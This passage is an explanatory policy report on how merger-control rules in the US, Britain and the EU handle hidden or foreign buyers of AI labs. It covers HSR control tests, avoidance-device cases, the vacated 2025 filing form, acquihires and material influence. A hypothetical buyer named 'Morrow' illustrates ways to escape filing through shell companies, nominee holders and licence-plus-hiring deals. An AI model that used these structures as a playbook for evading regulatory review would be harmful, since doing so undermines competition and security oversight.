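The buyer's "ultimate parent entity" must make the filing. This is the person or company at the top of the chain that nobody else controls. Under the FTC's rules, someone controls a company if they hold at least half of its votes or have a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. In a partnership without voting shares, control means a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the partnership dissolves.

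Morrow owns 60 percent at each level, so Morrow controls Holdco, Dealco and Bidco and is the ultimate parent of all three. The lawyer who holds Holdco's shares doesn't count, because the rules are based on beneficial ownership. The competition agencies would therefore get Morrow's name, which Bidco no longer has to report to the Treasury's ownership database.

The HSR test for control is mostly arithmetic, so it gives different results from the CFIUS definition. The only limited partner in Canyon Bridge's fund was presumably entitled to most of the profits, in which case it controlled the fund for HSR purposes despite its lack of management rights. But the Guangzhou company that installed its own manager as chairman of Farasis held only 16.1 percent, far too little to count as control based on votes alone.

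The gap is larger for state-owned buyers. The HSR rules don't treat a foreign government as an "entity", so the chain of control ends at the highest company below it. In an official example, two corporations controlled by the same foreign state count as unrelated. If one state-owned company held an AI lab and another company owned by the same state bought a rival lab, the filing rules would treat the two companies as separate.

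### A new company that nobody controls

A company can also be its own ultimate parent if no investor holds at least half of it. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes a new LLC in which two investors hold 49 percent each and an unrelated third holds 2 percent. Officials measure the size of this LLC without adding its investors' wealth.

A new company has no regular balance sheet, and LegalFix's *Section 801.11* reproduces the rule for measuring its size. The company counts its assets but leaves out the cash it will spend on the purchase and related expenses. Suppose the LLC's investors put in $505 million, of which $500 million pays for a quarter of the $2 billion AI company and $1 million pays the lawyers. The LLC's size is then $4 million, which is below the $26.8 million threshold, so it doesn't have to file. If it bought 51 percent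 for $1.02 billion, it would have to file, because the buyer's size doesn't matter in deals above $535.5 million.

The rule makes sense for competition purposes, because a company that holds only the money for one purchase has no business that could combine with the target's. An FTC letter from 1986 describes excluding the purchase money as a longstanding staff position. A security official would worry more about a buyer with no history, but the HSR Act wasn't written to address security concerns.

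The exception applies only if the three investors are independent. If the holder of the 2 percent was acting for Morrow, who owned one of the 49 percent stakes, Morrow would beneficially own 51 percent and be the ultimate parent, but the share register would not show it.

### Structures made to avoid filing

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90 Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) requires the agencies to ignore any transaction or "other device" that the parties use to avoid the duty to file, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. A 2026 article by HSF Kramer quotes the same text.

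The agencies have used this rule only occasionally, mostly against buyers who had someone else hold shares for them. In the 1980s several investors had an investment bank buy shares in companies that interested them, under agreements that let the investors take over the shares later. The government argued that the bank was acting as their agent. Donald Trump, one of those investors, settled in 1988 for $750,000.

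In the best-documented case, from March 2016, Toshiba urgently needed the money from selling its medical equipment business to Canon and couldn't wait for merger clearance. According to the FTC, the two companies split the purchase. Canon paid about $6 billion for options and one non-voting share, while a new special purpose company bought all the voting shares for $900. Neither purchase required a filing by itself. Canon filed later and used its options to take control that December.

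The agencies argued that Canon had really bought the business in March, because the new company stood to gain or lose almost nothing from the business's performance. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle, together less than 0.1 percent of the price. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR faces a much larger proposed penalty of $250 million for alleged HSR filing violations, which a court is still considering.

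FTC staff ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want its money quickly, but it could get the money only by skipping the waiting period. A structure chosen to save tax is acceptable even if it also removes the duty to file. The rule applies only if the parties would have had to report the deal without the structure, so a buyer who deliberately spends just under $133.9 million does not break it.

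### The 2025 form

On 10 February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer notification form, with parts that would have made a hidden investor easier to identify. The older form already required buyers to name many holders of 5 percent or more, but a limited partnership had to name only its general partner. The 2025 form also required the names of limited partners who held at least 5 percent and could help choose directors. Buyers had to describe their ownership structure and disclose recent subsidies from certain foreign governments and entities of concern, such as those of China and Russia. Congress had ordered the agencies in 2022 to collect the subsidy information.

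The new form would still have missed most of the investors on the Tomales Bay list, who apparently had no say over directors. It would have been more useful if one of Dealco's other investors, for example, had held a private right to nominate a director.

The form was compulsory for just over a year. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) explains that the FTC hadn't shown the changes were "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether deals break competition law. The FTC estimated that the form more than tripled the time and cost of filing. According to WilmerHale, the FTC objected that the judge had wrongly required it to identify an actual harmful merger that the extra information would have stopped.

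On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the newer form in force during the appeal, and the agencies went back to the older one. In May the court paused the case until 31 December 2026 (Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026)). The agencies want to publish a new proposal by then, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC seeks to pause HSR form appeal amid new rulemaking review* (2026). The older form has no question about foreign subsidies, although filers can still choose the newer, longer form.

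The FTC and Justice Department's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) considers asking filers whether they have met any legal duties to CFIUS. It also asks whether the premerger notification form reveals enough about sovereign wealth funds and the governments behind them.

Both questions could help, but a private foreign buyer of an AI lab often has no duty to notify CFIUS and could truthfully say so. The law allows the agencies to ask for what they need to judge harm to competition, so after the Texas ruling, a court might also reject a question that mainly helps security officials.

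### Why a shell company passes

American law prohibits purchases whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Officials often start with a measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

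Suppose the lab has 10 percent of its market. Bidco has no AI business, so its share is zero and the index doesn't rise. But if Morrow also secretly owns a rival with 20 percent, the true increase is 2 × 10 × 20 = 400. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 to a total above 1,800.

But if Bidco named Morrow truthfully and Morrow owned no other AI company, the agencies would probably have no reason to extend the review, even if Morrow was working for a hostile intelligence service.

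Officials elsewhere in government may never learn the buyer's name, because filings are confidential by law. The 2026 request for comment mentions asking parties for voluntary waivers so that the agencies could pass information to the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. Some parties must already send that department a copy of their filing. Both arrangements suggest that competition officials don't routinely share information with security officials.

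### Deals without a takeover

In an acquihire, a buyer hires a company's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Some officials call the AI versions "reverse acquihires". Large technology companies have also bought big minority stakes in AI labs and tied those investments to long supply contracts. The table lists the main cases, with the prices that the companies announced or the press reported.

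| Deal | What the larger company got | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2019 | A large stake, rights to use OpenAI's technology, and a major cloud customer | About $13 billion by 2023 | Britain found material influence but no later change of control |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023–2024 | A minority stake and a major cloud customer | $4 billion at the time of the British decision | Britain found that it had no power to review the deal |
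| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Two founders, most of the staff and a non-exclusive licence | About $650 million | Britain cleared it; Germany and the EU could not review it |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Two founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence | About $2.7 billion | A reported Justice Department inquiry, with no public action |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | 49 percent of the shares, without votes, and the chief executive | About $14.3 billion | No public challenge |
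| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | The founder, other key staff and a non-exclusive licence | $20 billion | A Justice Department inquiry, reported in September 2026 |

HSR filing rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets. HSF Kramer explains that the FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset, whatever it costs, and that hiring people isn't a purchase. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others. Shares that carry no present voting rights generally need no filing, so on the published terms, Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale AI was outside the rules too.

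Scale AI prepares training data for AI labs, so its owner could learn a lot about their plans. Two of its customers, Google and OpenAI, compete with Meta. Within days of the Meta deal, Google was reportedly planning to leave, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale. These customers reacted faster than any regulator, but only because they knew who the investor was. If Morrow had bought the 49 percent through Bidco, they would have had no reason to leave.

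### Inflection in Britain, Germany and the EU

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi. Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman moved to Microsoft to run a new consumer AI division, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed. Authorities in three jurisdictions had to decide whether this was a merger.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, along with a licence to its technology, counted as a merger. British merger law applies when two enterprises come under common ownership or control, and an enterprise can be part of a business. The CMA reasoned that the team and its know-how, together with the licence, were the core of what Inflection did. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and Inflection wasn't a strong competitor.

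Germany's Federal Cartel Office agreed in November 2024 that taking over Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a merger. German law covers some deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, but only if the target has substantial operations in Germany, which Inflection lacked.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger. Inflection's revenue was too small for the EU's ordinary thresholds, so seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal on their behalf. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a cancer test that the Commission couldn't accept such requests, the states withdrew theirs in September 2024.

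All three authorities looked beyond the deal's legal form, but none stopped it. The German and EU authorities lacked jurisdiction, and the British authority found the target too weak a competitor. The British reasoning is more relevant to hidden buyers because, under it, a group of employees with the right to use their old technology counts as a business that someone can acquire.

### Material influence

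The CMA can also review stakes well short of control if they give the investor material influence over the company's commercial policy. It normally presumes such influence above 25 percent of the votes and may examine stakes of 15 percent or more. It also considers board seats, expertise, and financial or supply arrangements. These thresholds are much lower than the 50 percent in the American filing rules.

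British law has two levels above material influence, de facto control and a controlling interest. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. In March 2025, after an inquiry that began in December 2023, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gone on to control it. The CMA considered Microsoft's part in Altman's return after the board fired him, and noted that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The 2019 step was too old to review, so the CMA had no merger it could investigate.

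In September 2024 the CMA found that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's deal with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies didn't together have a 25 percent share of any relevant supply. It didn't rule on how much influence Amazon had, which would not have changed the result. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

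Since January 2025, Parliament has also allowed the CMA to review a deal if one party supplies at least 33 percent of some good or service in Britain and has more than £350 million in British turnover, and the other party has a link to Britain. This should cover a dominant technology company's investment in a small AI lab, but it wouldn't cover a purchase by Bidco, which sells nothing.

### The Illumina ruling and small deals in the EU

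The case that ended the EU's Inflection inquiry concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, which bought Grail, the developer of a cancer test, for more than $7 billion. Grail had no revenue in Europe, so the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor those of any member state. The Commission still accepted a referral from France and other countries, prohibited the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it before the Commission's review was over.

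On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that member states can't refer a deal that they have no power to review under their own laws. The court reasoned that companies need to be able to tell in advance whether they must wait for clearance, and that the thresholds exist for that purpose. Illumina had separated from Grail by then.

Under the ruling, a member state can still refer a deal to the Commission if its own law gives it power to review that deal. Several member states, including Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, have laws that let their competition authorities call in deals below the normal thresholds.

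Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips, was the first prominent test. Nvidia reportedly paid about $700 million, and Run:ai had little revenue. Italian law lets the competition authority demand a filing within six months of completion if there is a concrete risk to competition and the companies' turnover is large enough, for example more than €5 billion worldwide. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the European Commission, which accepted the case in October 2024. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions that December, finding that customers would still have other software to choose from. Nvidia still challenged the referral in the EU's General Court, because such powers bring back the uncertainty that the Illumina ruling had seemed to remove.

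Call-in powers are useful when a very large company buys a very small one. Officials can use them only when a deal poses a risk to competition, so the powers don't help with a buyer who has money but no market share.

### What American agencies have done

In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It described how investors can gain rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical and business information, and how labs can come to depend on their investors' computing power. The study led to no public case against any of the companies.

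In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would investigate acquihires, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). The request for comment that month raised the possibility of changing the filing rules to cover them, along with some non-exclusive licences. The FTC made a similar change in 2013, when it extended the rules to certain pharmaceutical licences.

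In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding acquihires before they close. No agency seems to have blocked or undone an acquihire. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes the first half of 2026 as a more permissive period for American technology mergers in general.

#### The Groq inquiry

Groq competes with Nvidia in designing chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia bought a licence to Groq's technology and hired its president, its core engineers and its founder, Jonathan Ross. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion instead of $20 billion. Groq still exists, runs a cloud service and can license its technology to others.

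The Justice Department began looking into Nvidia's Groq deal soon after it was announced and has formally asked Nvidia for information. It wants to know whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, writes that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system promoting innovation. Stanciuc notes that this defends the result but doesn't explain the structure.

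HSF Kramer argues that the avoidance rule doesn't fit Nvidia's deal with Groq. In the earlier cases, someone held shares on the real buyer's behalf, or the buyer paid in full and took over later. In the Groq deal, nobody acted as a front for Nvidia, no second step is planned, and Groq can still sell the technology it licensed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal reply that a licence is worth much less to anyone else now that the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia.

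The senators seem right about the economic effect, but that may not settle the legal question. Under the FTC staff's test, wanting to skip the review would be enough to make the structure a device for avoiding it. Officials would still have to show that a licence and a round of hiring amounted to a purchase of assets. They could borrow reasoning from the British and German decisions on Inflection, though those were made under different laws.

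A fine for failing to file might not deter a company of Nvidia's size. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 a day, so a full year of fines would total about $19 million, or 0.1 percent of the $20 billion price. The agencies' power to challenge a deal under competition law is a more serious threat, and they have it whether or not anyone had to report the deal.

#### The case for acquihires

Supporters say these deals let a startup's founders and investors get paid quickly. The startup receives the licence fee and can use it to pay off its investors, as American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* explains. A conventional purchase might fail after a year under review, and by then the startup could have lost its best people. Investors who expect to get their money back also have more reason to fund the next AI company. Employees are free to change jobs, and a law that treated every group hire as a merger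 would limit that freedom.

The benefits can be uneven. When Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers of the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025 for a reported $2.4 billion, it left most employees behind, and many of them initially expected little or nothing from the deal. Another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained within days. The argument about speed supports shorter reviews as much as it supports no review. A short notice to the FTC for very expensive licences that come with a group hire would be a small burden on the parties and would let officials look at the deal before the staff moved.

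### Could a foreign buyer do the same?

A foreign buyer could structure a deal the same way. Bidco could pay a struggling lab for a non-exclusive licence to its models and training methods, and hire its twenty best researchers. The lab's ownership wouldn't change, and the parties probably wouldn't have to report the deal under the HSR Act.

CFIUS's power to review it is less certain. CFIUS can review a takeover only if it involves the purchase of a US business, and software alone isn't one. Staff, technology and know-how together look much more like a business. CFIUS could adopt the reasoning the CMA used for Inflection, but it doesn't seem to have done so in any public case.

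Congress considered covering this situation in the 2018 law but left most of it out. The first version of the bill would have let CFIUS review some arrangements in which an American company gave a foreign one both intellectual property and the support needed to use it. After companies objected, lawmakers dropped the provision and relied on export controls instead. Those controls can stop a company from sharing listed technology with foreigners, even inside the United States. But model weights are no longer on the list, so this protection is weak for an AI lab.

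Britain is better placed to catch such deals because ministers can call in a licence of software or algorithms for review on security grounds, though nobody has to notify them of one. The EU's new screening regulation covers investments in companies, so it probably wouldn't apply to a deal that only licenses technology and hires some staff. China went furthest in the Manus case, where it extended its scrutiny to technology and engineers that had left the country.

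An acquihire would give Morrow less than buying the lab would. The lab would keep its remaining staff, its computing contracts and its right to license the same models to others, and Morrow would have no say in what the lab did next. An acquihire at a top lab would also be hard to keep quiet, because well-known researchers want to know who is paying them, and reporters notice when a group of them leaves for an unknown company. Five engineers leaving a small, insolvent lab for an American employer with an ordinary website would attract much less attention.
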